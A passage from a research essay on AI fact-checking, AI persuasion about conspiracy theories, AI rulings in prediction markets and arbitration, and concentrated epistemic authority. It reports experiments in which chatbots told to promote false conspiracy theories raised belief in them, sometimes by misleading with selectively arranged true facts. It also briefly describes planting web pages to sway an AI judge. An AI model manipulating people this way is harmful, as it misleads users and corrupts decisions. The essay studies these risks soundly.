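To find out why, the same three researchers later ran two experiments with 2,193 people, reported in *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026). They removed one feature of the conversation at a time. The effect persisted when they warned people that the AI would try to change their minds, presented the exchange as a debate, halved the length of the AI's answers, or replaced the conversation with a single tailored message. It shrank substantially only when they told the AI to persuade without facts or arguments.

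When chatbots reduce conspiracy beliefs, deference to a machine does not seem to be the reason. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found that the dialogues worked even when people thought the AI was a human. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, concluded that their chatbots succeeded despite people seeing them as AI.

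Conversations with an AI reduce belief in conspiracy theories less when facts are scarce. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, tested such conversations within days of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. On a scale from 0 to 100, belief fell by about 7 points relative to people who chatted with an AI about something else, and by about 6 relative to people who read a list of the known facts. After the attempt on Trump, when the public knew almost nothing about the gunman's motives, the AI argued less from evidence and more often urged caution. One to two months later, the researchers found mixed evidence of an effect on other conspiracy beliefs.

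If facts are what persuade people, invented facts might work just as well. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues tested this on 3,996 Americans, each of whom named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Nearly all the theories were false. The researchers told the AI to argue either for or against the theory each person named.

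| Model | Fall in belief when arguing against | Rise in belief when arguing for |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | 12.1 | 13.6 |
| Standard GPT-4o | 12.9 | 11.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate claims | 11.0 | 4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.1 | 23.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 25.3 | 16.1 |
| Grok 4 | 18.5 | 20.9 |

So the method can implant a false belief about as well as it corrects one, unless something restrains the model. People in the first of these experiments showed little sign of noticing when the AI misled them. They rated the AI that argued for conspiracy theories as about as unbiased as the one that argued against them, and they rated its arguments as stronger.

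Developers can restrain models to some extent. When told to promote a theory, GPT-5.2 mostly argued against it instead, and belief in the theory fell by 14 points. Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate claims cut its effect by about two-thirds, partly because the model sometimes ended up arguing against the theory. The remaining effect came largely from true statements that the model selected or arranged to mislead. A fact-checking system that verified an answer one sentence at a time would miss this.

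Arguing for the truth did have some advantages. When the AI argued against a theory, 16% of people in the first experiment moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% when it argued in favour. A second conversation that corrected the AI's false claims lowered belief to 5.8 points below its starting level. In the last experiment, arguments against a theory made people much less willing to post in support of it, while arguments in favour had little effect on what they would post. But the researchers provided the correction immediately, and someone misled by a chatbot at home may never get one.

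### What people say about trust

There is still little information on public attitudes to AI fact-checkers, as Glauser (2026) notes in *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?* The trust people report in surveys may also be a poor guide to their behaviour. Glauser describes an experiment led by Cameron Martel, a marketing professor at Johns Hopkins, in which more than 14,000 Americans saw true and false headlines. Warning labels from human fact-checkers reduced the sharing of false headlines by roughly 25%, and by more than 16% even among people with low trust in fact-checkers.

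High trust in AI is not a sign of good judgment either. In the experiments in which AI argued for or against conspiracy theories, people who said they trusted AI moved further toward whichever side it argued, while frequent users of AI moved less. Trust in AI also rose slightly more after conversations with the model that promoted a theory than after those with the model that argued against it. A company therefore can't show that its chatbot is trustworthy just by reporting that trust in it has risen.

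### Who asks Grok, and who reads the answer

People in these experiments had little choice about consulting a checker, whereas people on X choose whether to ask one. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, studied 169,137 posts in which users called on Grok between 7 March and 28 May 2025, its first twelve weeks of public replies. About 18% of the posts asked it to verify a claim, and 37% asked for other information. The median answer had 44 views and no likes, reposts or replies, so Grok mostly informed the person who had asked.

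In this random sample of Grok's replies, 76.8% of users asked Grok something only once, and 1.5% asked five times or more. The true share of one-time users is probably lower, because a random sample of replies will miss many repeat questions from the same person. Many people may also have been trying out a new feature.

As in Wack and Warren's later sample, Grok was much faster than Community Notes. The median request to verify a post came about six hours after the post, and the median first shown note came 21 hours after it. For 85.7% of the posts that eventually had a shown note, someone had asked Grok about the post before the note appeared. Bobek and colleagues did not measure whether Grok was right or whether people believed it.

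Some people may call on Grok to avoid an argument. *Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X* (Caramancion, 2026) compared 50 corrections that people wrote themselves with 50 that used Grok, on subjects such as vaccines and election denial. Within 24 hours, 36 of the people who wrote their own corrections had received a personal attack, compared with none of those who used Grok.

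The two groups of corrections were not alike, which weakens the comparison. The Grok group included posts that merely asked whether a claim was true, which is less confrontational than telling someone they are wrong. Caramancion also included only corrections with at least one reply. A post that tags Grok normally gets a reply from Grok, so it could qualify even if no other person had responded. The paper doesn't report that a second person checked which replies counted as attacks. Caramancion also did not measure whether people changed their minds, and a polite reply doesn't show that they did.

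### Good reasons to accept a verdict

Someone can have good reasons to accept a verdict that turns out to be wrong. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) therefore objects to judging reliance on AI only by the outcome. It argues that a person should accept an AI's advice when, given what they know at the time, the AI is more likely to be right than they are. For example, an unsure person who is right 60% of the time should follow an AI that is right 99.999% of the time, even though the AI will occasionally be wrong.

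In the 2024 experiment, ChatGPT was unsure about 15 headlines, 13 of which were true. Anyone who knew this would have had good reason to believe a headline more after an "unsure" verdict, even though this would have misled them about the two false ones. The participants did not know it, so those who became more inclined to believe the two false headlines did not have that reason.

To rely on Grok sensibly, its users would likewise need to know how often it is right about the kind of claim they are asking about, and whether its "true" verdicts are as reliable as its "false" ones.

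Evidence can partly make up for a missing track record. Fok and Weld use a maze to illustrate this. If an AI only reports that the maze has a way out, a person must trust it or solve the maze, but if it draws the route, the person can quickly check it. They argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it makes the AI's answer easier to check. An account of how the AI reached its answer may make people more confident without helping them spot a mistake.

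Warren and colleagues tested how people use evidence that is easy to reach. They gave 208 people eight claims, each with an AI verdict and two documents that opened on the same screen. Half the verdicts were wrong. For each claim, people could accept the verdict or decide that more research was needed. They accepted 73% of the correct verdicts and 36% of the incorrect ones. They could tell the difference to some extent, but about a third of the verdicts they accepted were wrong. Adding a written explanation of the verdict, or of the AI's uncertainty, did not significantly change how often they accepted it.

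Almost two-thirds of the participants opened both documents for every claim. In earlier studies that Warren and colleagues cite, only 10–28% of people clicked links to outside sources. The difference may be due to convenience, though the participants also knew their task was to evaluate the verdicts. Most of Grok's answers on X include no source to open.

Across the whole sample, participants who reported more trust in the AI accepted more of its verdicts. But Warren and colleagues report the opposite within each of the three groups that made up the sample, and they do not explain the contradiction.

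The form of the evidence also affects how well people check an AI's answers. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked AI-generated answers using a full document, a few passages retrieved from it, or an AI's explanation of whether the document supported the answer. With the passages, they did about as well as with the full document and took less time. The AI explanations were also quick to use, but people relied on them too much and made more mistakes. A fact-checking chatbot could therefore quote the relevant lines of its source next to the verdict, so readers don't have to depend on its summary.

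People who leave checking evidence to an AI may get less of the practice it requires. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, had 67 people judge whether news items were real or fake over the course of a month. Discussing an item with an AI improved their accuracy by 21% on average. But by the fourth week, their unaided accuracy on new items was 15.3% lower than at the start. The study was small and everyone in it used the AI, so the decline may have other causes, such as boredom. The researchers had also removed the six of 55 items that the AI had misjudged beforehand, so participants had little chance to practise catching its mistakes.

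## AI rulings that bind the parties

Adjudication means deciding a dispute under agreed rules in a way that ends it. Unlike a fact-check, it binds the losing side.

An adjudicator needs more than accurate answers about facts. A ruling based on a wrong date can be harder to correct than a Grok fact-check with the same error, because the losing side may already have paid. The parties also have a reason to influence an adjudicator that controls their money. And an adjudicator has to interpret the rules, because the parties can agree on everything that happened and still disagree about whether it meets the terms of their contract.

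### How prediction markets settle bets

Prediction markets adjudicate thousands of small questions. People there trade contracts on future events, and a typical contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Somebody then has to rule on whether it happened. At Kalshi, an American exchange, staff check the outcome against sources named in advance, and a committee handles unclear cases. Its rival Polymarket relies on UMA, a separate system that lets the holders of a digital token vote on disputes. Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, and Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, describe how UMA works:

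1. The contract sets the question, the deadline and the rules for deciding the outcome.
2. Somebody proposes an outcome and puts down a deposit.
3. Other people have between two hours and two days to challenge it. If nobody does, the outcome stands.
4. A challenge can lead to a new proposal or to a vote. Votes count in proportion to the tokens people have staked, and voting takes two to four days.
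5. The winning answer settles the contract, and people who voted for another answer lose some of their tokens.

People challenge only about 1.5% of proposals, so most bets settle quickly and cheaply. But the disputed markets can be large. Wen and colleagues counted $972 million of trading in Polymarket events that had led to a dispute by October 2025.

### Did Zelensky wear a suit?

One of those disputes was over whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had worn a suit. He had made a point of wearing military-style outfits during the war. A Polymarket contract would pay "Yes" if somebody photographed or filmed him in a suit between 22 May and 30 June 2025. On 24 June he went to a NATO event in a black jacket and trousers that seemed to be made from the same fabric, according to Protos' *Polymarket suitgate*. The BBC called the outfit a "black suit".

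Nobody doubted the pictures. People who had bet on "Yes" pointed out that the contract depended on a consensus of credible reporting, and that several news outlets had described a suit. The other side had a precedent from May, when UMA's voters ruled that a similar outfit was not a suit, according to The Defiant's *Polymarket Caught in Crossfire Over Zelenskyy Suit Bet*.

Someone proposed "Yes" as the outcome, others challenged it, and the question went to a vote three times. Polymarket Guide's *Market Resolution and Response* gives the results. The first two votes, each with more than 90% support, found that he had not yet worn a suit. In the third, held after the deadline, 93.25% chose "No", and the market closed on 8 July after $242 million of trading.

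A fact-checker could have just described the outfit and noted that newspapers called it a suit, but the voters had to choose between two reasonable readings of the word. If press reports were the test, "Yes" had the better argument, but traders who knew about the May ruling had good reason to expect "No". More evidence about the clothes would not have settled whether the press reports or the ruling should count for more. An AI judge might have paid the "Yes" side instead, since Grok's replies to people described the outfit as a suit, according to Boorghani's *Polymarket Embroiled in $160M Controversy Over Whether Zelensky Wore a Suit*.

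Losing traders suspected that large token holders had fixed the vote. The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves* reported that UMA's tokens were worth only $95 million in total, and that the ten largest voters held about 30% of the tokens in an average vote. Comparing that $95 million with the market's $242 million trading volume exaggerates the incentive to fix the vote, because volume counts the same contract each time it changes hands. The ten largest voters also could not have produced this result alone. If they cast 30% of the votes and all chose "No", about 90% of the remaining votes were also for "No".

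But those other voters may not have been independent. One prominent trader, quoted by Cryptonewz (2025), complained that the penalty for losing encourages people to vote the way they expect the majority to vote. Contributors to Community Notes have a similar incentive, but for UMA voters it is financial. UMA's co-founder denied that anyone had manipulated the vote.

In June 2026, a similar dispute over whether an interim agreement counted as "permanent" stalled a $345 million market on peace with Iran (Dina, 2026, *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*). A lawsuit alleges that Polymarket's way of settling bets is open to manipulation (Vigna, 2026, *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines*).

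Tighter wording does not prevent every dispute. One contract concerns activity in bitcoin wallets belonging to Satoshi Nakamoto, the currency's unidentified creator. It relies on one company's list of wallets, so no one has to determine who Nakamoto is. Traders still challenged two proposals to settle the contract as "Yes", according to EconoTimes' *Polymarket Puts Bitcoin (BTC) Contract on Satoshi Wallets Into Final Review*.

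### How often language models settle a market correctly

Software already settles some bets without a vote. Chainlink, a company that supplies data to blockchains, provides the prices that decide Polymarket's five- and fifteen-minute bets on cryptocurrencies. Chainlink's *The DeFi Moment for Prediction Markets* describes a system, still under construction, for questions that a number alone can't settle, such as whether a geopolitical event has occurred.

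Kota tested language models on 1,189 questions that Kalshi had already settled, treating Kalshi's rulings as correct. Three small or older models, from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Meta, each received the same ten or fewer web sources per question. Individually they were right 81–82% of the time, and a vote weighted by their confidence was right 83.4% of the time. Answering "No" to everything would have scored 59%. Accuracy depended heavily on the subject:

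| Subject | Questions | Correct rulings by weighted vote |
|---|---|---|
| Sports | 269 | 92.9% |
| Elections | 80 | 91.3% |
| Entertainment | 230 | 87.8% |
| Politics | 311 | 79.4% |
| Cryptocurrency | 59 | 66.1% |
| Companies | 50 | 58.0% |

Some of the mistakes came from poor evidence. The models received only old forecasts when asked whether the S&P 500 share index had passed a certain level, and all three answered "No" when they should have answered that the evidence was insufficient. Other mistakes came from misreading the question. One contract depended on whether the word "Star" appeared in the lyrics of a Taylor Swift album, but one model looked for a performer called Star.

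Voting helped little because the models tended to fail on the same questions. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right about 91% of the time. Agreement still helped predict accuracy. When the models split two to one, the majority was right only 58% of the time. When all three agreed and their average confidence was above the median, they were right on 97.9% of 563 questions.

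Kota suggests letting AI settle that last group and sending the rest to people. The AI would still make 12 wrong rulings, and people would have to decide more than half of the questions, compared with the 1.5% of proposals now challenged at UMA. People would have fewer questions to decide if an AI proposed every outcome and traders kept their right to challenge it. Newer models with better search would probably make fewer mistakes, but a challenge period would still be useful for disputes about wording.

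Chainlink had earlier tested GPT-4o on 1,660 settled Polymarket questions. Kota reports that the model was right on 99.7% of the sports questions but only 84.3% of the political ones. Chainlink chose markets with more than $100,000 of trading, which probably had plenty of press coverage, and did not exclude events the model might have learned about in training.

Wen and colleagues asked five models to rule on 259 markets, all of them disputed, and compared the answers with the final outcomes under UMA. Agreement ranged from 71% for a search version of GPT-4o to 90% for DeepSeek V3.1. Because the test scored agreement with UMA, a model that called Zelensky's outfit a suit would be marked wrong even if it had the better argument. The researchers relied on instructions to stop the models from searching for anything published after the ruling, so a model that ignored the instructions could have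 found the answer.

AI might be more useful for checking contracts before anyone bets on them. Kalshi uses an AI system built on Anthropic's Claude to look for holes in new contracts, according to *Kalshi's record $18B month was powered by a secret AI named Harrison*. Such checks may not catch every troublesome contract. When Wen and colleagues gave four models the rules of 1,098 events, half of which had led to disputes, the best model correctly identified whether an event had been disputed only 57% of the time.

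### The AI Arbitrator

The American Arbitration Association (AAA), which runs private dispute resolution for businesses, launched its AI Arbitrator on 3 November 2025. It handles two-party construction disputes that an arbitrator can decide from documents alone. The AAA trained it on past construction awards and expert-labelled examples, according to the AAA's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025).

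Both parties must agree to use the AI system. They submit their arguments and evidence, and the AI summarises them for the parties to correct. It then analyses the main issues and drafts an award. A human arbitrator reviews this work, can revise or reject it, and issues the final award.

A human arbitrator makes the final decision in cases that use the AI Arbitrator, but it is hard to know how much the human really decides. The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* explains that the parties see the summaries but not the AI's analysis of the main issues or its draft award, so they cannot tell how much the arbitrator changed. The law firm KJK's *AAA-ICDR Introduces AI Arbitrator* (2026) warns that arbitrators may rely too much on the AI's analysis. The AAA could test this by giving arbitrators old case files with draft awards, some containing deliberate errors, and counting how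 many errors they catch.

By March 2026 the AAA's AI Arbitrator had not produced an award, partly because both sides have to consent, according to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026). The AAA advertises rulings that are 20–25% faster and at least 35% cheaper, figures that Faegre Drinker's *Use of AI in Arbitral Institutions* traces to early testing. The AAA also told Bloomberg that cases would take 30–45 days, down from 60–75, a cut of 40–50%. It quoted these savings before the system had issued any awards, so they are best read as forecasts.

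Mistakes in arbitration are hard to undo. Under the Federal Arbitration Act, American courts can set aside an award if the arbitrator was biased, committed misconduct or exceeded the powers the parties had granted, but they generally can't examine the reasoning. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) reports that David Horton, a law professor at UC Davis, doubts that an invented citation alone would be enough to set aside an award.

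Courts have only begun to consider how much an arbitrator may leave to AI. In *LaPaglia v. Valve*, the losing party accused an AAA arbitrator of using ChatGPT to decide the case, but a federal court in California dismissed the petition for lack of jurisdiction. A Canadian decision set aside an award for relying too heavily on AI, according to Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions*.

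### Two AIs argue before a judge

A human judge may struggle to spot mistakes in an AI's analysis. AI safety researchers hope that debate will help. In a debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before the judge, and each has a reason to expose the other's false or weak claims. Li and colleagues suggested this method for Community Notes.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested the idea on 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had already checked against scientific papers. They recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about the disease and half with sceptical ones. Each person first judged whether a claim was true. In the debates, two copies of GPT-4o then argued for and against it over three rounds, and the person could question both. In the other sessions, a single GPT-4o adviser argued for an answer that was right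 about half the time. There were 448 sessions of each kind, and the share of correct judgments changed as follows:

| People judging | Before debate | After debate | Before single adviser | After single adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Debate helped both groups by about seven points. People with mainstream views were right 15.2 points more often after a debate than after hearing a single adviser. The difference for sceptics was 4.7 points, which could easily be chance.

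Those gaps depend on how bad the adviser was. People were right about 84% of the time after hearing a correct adviser and 37% after hearing a wrong one. If an adviser is right with probability a, their expected accuracy is therefore:

accuracy = 0.84a + 0.37(1 − a)

This reaches debate's 70% when a is about 0.7. If people responded the same way to an adviser that was right 90% of the time, they would reach about 79%, well above debate. Debate is more valuable as protection against an adviser that may be wrong or dishonest, since someone who hears only that adviser has no opponent to point out the problem. The debate sessions lasted about 11 minutes per claim, which is reasonable for a contract dispute but too long for every post on X.

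Other results are mixed. Rahman and colleagues cite an earlier study in which debate helped non-experts reach up to 88% accuracy on difficult reading questions. On the Kalshi questions, Kota also tried having three models read each other's reasoning and vote again, without a separate judge. Their accuracy was only 76%. Kota blamed confident models for talking others out of correct answers, but after reading the others' arguments, models changed 45 answers from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right, so nearly all of the drop from 83% was there before the discussion.

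None of these experiments tested a dispute like the one over the suit. Debaters could have argued for following the newspapers or the May ruling, but the judge would still have needed a rule for choosing between them.

### Should an AI have the last word?

The simplest argument for AI judges is that they are cheap. Kota puts the cost of a ruling by UMA's own AI system at about half a cent, although the same paper gives the system's accuracy as 90% in one place and 78% in another. Many disputes are too small to justify paying a lawyer, so without a cheap option they may get no ruling.

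AI judges could also be more consistent than people. In the tests by Wen and colleagues, Alibaba's Qwen Max gave the same answer all three times on 96% of the disputes, though GPT-4o did so on only 64%. Consistent rulings let people plan, as the traders who relied on the May precedent did. But if many platforms use similar models, a losing party may get the same wrong answer on all of them.

a16z crypto's *AI judges scale prediction markets*, published by a venture investor, argues that AI judges would be harder to manipulate. A market could choose a model and its instructions before trading starts and let everyone inspect them. Nobody could then bribe the judge or quietly change its instructions. But a dishonest trader could also run the same model in private, testing planted web pages until one produced the desired ruling. A contract can reduce this risk by limiting the judge to a few named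 sources, as Kalshi does for its staff.

Many lawyers object to AI judges even if they are accurate. *AI in arbitration and its effect on juniors in law firms* (Saluja and Chatterjee, 2026) reports that arbitration practitioners at an August 2026 event accepted AI for administrative and other supporting tasks but not for the ultimate decision. Familiarity may soften this view. In a survey described in the American Arbitration Association's *Trust in Legal AI Grows with Experience* (2026), professionals who regularly used AI trusted it more, but people who already trusted AI may have been more willing to use it.

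Consent is a better answer to the objection. Two companies may settle a dispute by any fair method they both choose, and if they prefer a quick AI ruling to a slow human one, it is hard to see who is wronged. American law may not allow this, however. Amy Schmitz, a law professor at Ohio State University, told Bloomberg it was questionable whether courts would enforce an award no human had approved. In January 2026, the California Senate passed a bill to stop arbitrators from delegating their decisions to generative AI.

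Consent is also a weaker defence outside business disputes. The AAA expects to extend its tool to consumer and employment cases, where one side often writes the contract and the other has to accept it. A builder who is asked to opt in after a dispute has begun can compare the AI with a human arbitrator and refuse, but a worker who has to sign an arbitration clause to get a job may not have that choice.

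## Epistemic authority and its concentration

A source has epistemic authority when people accept its word in place of their own assessment of the evidence, as most patients do with a doctor's diagnosis. This authority depends on people believing the source, whereas an arbitrator can end a dispute without convincing the loser. Some critics worry that a few AI systems could come to hold a great deal of epistemic authority.

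The philosopher Linda Zagzebski gave an influential account of when such acceptance is reasonable. McMyler, in *Epistemic Authority, Preemption, and Normative Power*, quotes her description of an authority as someone I allow to "stand in for me" in trying to reach the truth. On her view, the authority's belief replaces my own reasons on the question rather than adding to them. Zagzebski (2014), in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, calls this pre-emption. She thinks it is justified if I have judged conscientiously that I am more likely to reach the truth by believing the authority than by working it out myself. In her 2012 book, *Epistemic Authority*, she allows that an object or a strategy can play this role as well as a person, so a machine could also qualify.

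Authority is different from expertise. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, defines an expert as someone who has a substantial body of true beliefs in a field and can use it to answer new questions. That is a fixed standard, whereas authority depends on who is asking. A passer-by who saw the Boston crowd on 18 October is no expert on crowds but is an authority for somebody who stayed at home. People also confuse authority with popularity and with the power to enforce a decision:

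| Standing | What it consists of | Example of having it without authority |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Knowing a field well | A virologist whom the public ignores |
| Popularity | Being asked often | A chatbot that people tag as a joke |
| Power to enforce | Making decisions that take effect regardless | The token holders who ruled on Zelensky's suit |

Philosophers disagree about whether an AI system can be an authority. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, contrasts two views. The first requires an authority to have beliefs and be able to give reasons for them, which may exclude AI. The second requires only that it be in a better position to provide reliable knowledge. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that language models produce text that looks like judgment without exercising judgment. Even if that is so, people sensibly trust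 a thermometer, which has no beliefs, over their own sense of the temperature. Reliability is the better test for someone who only wants to know whether a post is true.

### How far to defer

The argument for always deferring to a chatbot is arithmetic. Suppose a chatbot is right about 90% of claims and a reader about 70%, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on 34 claims in a hundred, and the chatbot will be right on 27 of those. A reader who always defers will be right 90% of the time, while one who overrules the chatbot on a random half of the disagreements will be right 80% of the time.

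But people can overrule it selectively. Someone who was on Boston Common that day, for example, would have been foolish to believe Grok's date. Lange therefore treats an AI's answer as a strong reason to weigh alongside the user's own reasons. The user should normally defer, except when the question lies outside the system's validated domain, the system has shown bias or repeated errors, an equally reliable authority disagrees, or the user has evidence that the system probably did not consider.

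This is good advice, but it is hard to follow on X because Grok's replies are unlikely to include a warning about the kinds of question it handles badly. Lange also points out that AI systems do not hesitate or show doubt as a human expert might, so their mistakes look much like their correct answers.

### The case for worry

The worry about concentration combines five claims:

1. People defer to a source that is usually right.
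2. A few systems supply most of the verdicts.
3. Those systems tend to make the same mistakes.
4. The companies that run them can change their answers.
5. People who defer lose the means to notice when an answer is wrong.

If all five are true, a single error or slanted instruction could mislead a great many people, with few left to correct it. More accurate AI would not remove the problem, because people would have more reason to defer to it.

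Decent evidence supports the first claim. In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, people accepted 36% of incorrect AI verdicts even when the evidence was on the same screen. According to Indicator, the most common message sent to Grok on X in its first six months of public replies was a request to check whether something was true.

But people who question an AI system do not always defer to its answer. Wack and Warren had a model sort their sample of queries, and it classed 24.4% as rhetorical or as containing no question. Bobek and colleagues classed 12.5% of all prompts to Grok as debate, in which users challenged a view or looked for arguments to support one. Many of these users wanted support for their position more than an authoritative answer.

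The public also seems to have a realistic idea of Grok's verdicts. In September 2026, Wack and Warren asked 1,000 American adults how often Grok answers "true" when asked to check a claim. The median guess was between 45% and 54%, close to the real figure. The survey did not ask how often people thought Grok was right, which matters more for deference.

### Who writes the notes

The second claim is easiest to test on Community Notes because X publishes the data. In May 2026, when eight AI accounts were writing half of all notes shown, Indicator described the people behind the AI writers as "a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers".

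That description turned out to be mostly wrong. After X's engineers published their paper on the Community Writer, DiResta (2026) reported in *Briefing* that the program ran six accounts. In September, those accounts wrote more than 90% of all notes by AI writers and 55% of all notes shown. Public data had shown the concentration months earlier, but outsiders did not learn who was behind it until X disclosed it.

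Human authorship was concentrated too. In 2024 the top 1% of authors wrote almost a third of helpful notes, according to a study that Indicator described. But between 30,000 and 40,000 people wrote at least one note in a typical month that year, so the top 1% must have included at least 300 people. They had no common employer and did not all use the same model.

X's accounts owe their share mainly to scale, not to much better writing. Counting the notes they deleted, about 9% of their notes became visible, which DiResta says is in line with other leading AI writers and worse than some of the most prolific people. In June they produced about 240,000 drafts and about 3,600 shown notes, or roughly 67 drafts for each shown note. They were also first to cover 90% of the posts that another AI writer covered. X says all AI writers face the same rules, but its engineers can use Grok and search posts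 on X for free, while outsiders have to pay.

X's main defence is that people still choose which notes appear. Miller and colleagues argue that AI can increase the supply of notes while human raters keep that decision. In late 2025, Columbia Journalism Review found two mistaken AI-written notes that raters had kept off the site. One placed an event of September 2025 "after Trump's presidency ended", and the other called the sitting president a private citizen.

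Raters can check note writers by rejecting notes, but they have less power than the writers because they can only approve notes that someone has proposed. Whoever writes most of the notes largely decides which posts, sources and wording raters consider.

Defenders can also point out that fact-checking has always had few gatekeepers. A small number of organisations did most of America's political fact-checking, and the industry relied heavily on Meta's money. Zagzebski's examples of traditional authority include the Catholic Church, whose authority has been far greater than that of six accounts on a social network. Readers today also have alternatives. Renault and colleagues found a partisan split between Grok's users and Perplexity's, so neither chatbot serves as fact-checker for the whole public.

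These comparisons show that concentration is normal, but not that it is harmless. X's position is also unusual in that its parent company owns the network, the program that writes most of the visible corrections, and the chatbot that people ask for a second opinion. PolitiFact did not own the network on which politicians made their claims.

### Three checkers or three copies

A second opinion is worth much less if it comes from the same source as the first. Suppose three checkers label claims true or false, and each is right 90% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all three will be right on 72.9% of claims and exactly two on another 24.3%, so the majority will be right 97.2% of the time. If the three are copies of one checker, the majority will be right only 90% of the time.

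Real systems fall somewhere in between. One simple way to picture this is to suppose that the three checkers repeat a single source on some claims and judge the rest independently:

| Claims on which all three repeat one source | Majority is right | All three are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.2% | 0.1% |
| A quarter | 95.4% | 2.6% |
| Half | 93.6% | 5.1% |
| All | 90.0% | 10.0% |

When checkers copy their verdicts on a quarter of claims, the majority verdict's accuracy falls by less than two percentage points, but unanimous agreement becomes much less reliable. A unanimous verdict is wrong about once in 730 cases when checkers are independent, but about once in 31 with this much copying.

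Philosophers have argued about how much to discount such agreement. Goldman criticised the idea that a layperson should simply count the experts on each side. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that counting is often a bad idea, but argues that an opinion which depends on another can sometimes add weight. He has a point. When Grok repeated Factnameh's findings about the school in Minab, its agreement would have added weight if it reliably picked good reports over bad ones, but not if it repeated whatever it found first.

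Several studies have measured how far the errors of AI models coincide. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested pairs drawn from 15 models on claims with known answers. If two models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then:

share of false claims that both accept = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

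For two models that each accept 10% of false claims, the result is 1% if ρ is zero and 10% if ρ is one.

Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different developers did little to prevent shared errors. They used simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal calculations. The average error correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same family of models and 0.26 for pairs from different families, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so it may be better to choose a second model for its accuracy than because it comes from another company.

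The same researchers devised a way to find some shared errors without knowing the truth. They gave each model a statement and its opposite, such as that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, so if two models each accept both, they share an error. Suppose that two models both accept the false statement in 10 of 100 such pairs, and both also accept the true one in six of those. The check will reveal those six but miss the other four, in which the models are wrong but consistent, as Grok was about the fire in Tehran.

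Larger panels of models suffer from the same problem. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the average correlation between the errors of nine AI judges was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation)

With nine judges, the result is 2.18, and adding more similar judges could not raise it above about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong at once on 5.1% of the items. If their errors had been independent, this would be expected on fewer than one item in the whole test.

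Better models may still share the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models chose the same wrong answer more often, even when they came from different companies.

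That comparison probably overstates the problem, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and would attract people too. The answer key can also be wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) looked at exam questions on which all 37 of its models were marked wrong, and found that in some cases the models agreed because the test was flawed. Studies of professional fact-checkers face the same difficulty. Even so, a few bad questions are unlikely to explain why nine judges are worth about two.

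Systems can also share errors by reading the same material or each other's output. Arab News, citing NewsGuard, reported that in June 2025 Grok and Perplexity both wrongly confirmed a rumour that China had sent military cargo planes to Tehran. In the Boston case, Grok told people that "multiple fact-checks" dated the video to 2017, according to That's Nonsense's *Grok inspired Misinformation reveals a premature dependence on “fact Checking AI”*, but there was only an unapproved draft by another AI system.

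X is especially exposed to this loop. Versions of Grok write the Community Writer's notes, and Grok the chatbot cites Community Notes in its answers. A careful user who compares Grok's reply with the note under the post may think two sources agree, even though Grok largely produced both.

### What an owner can change

A single change to an AI system can quickly affect answers to people who asked about something else. In May 2025, Grok replied to unrelated questions with comments about "white genocide", which xAI blamed on an unauthorised change. Arab News noted that xAI's founder, Elon Musk, had claimed that South Africa's leaders were "openly pushing for genocide" of white people, but this does not prove that he had anything to do with the change.

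Musk has also publicly complained about Grok's sources. After it cited Media Matters, a liberal watchdog that he has targeted in several lawsuits, he wrote, "Shame on you, Grok" and "Your sourcing is terrible." Grok was evidently giving answers that its owner disliked, which can be read as reassuring, but Musk, unlike most critics of a chatbot's sources, is in a position to have them changed.

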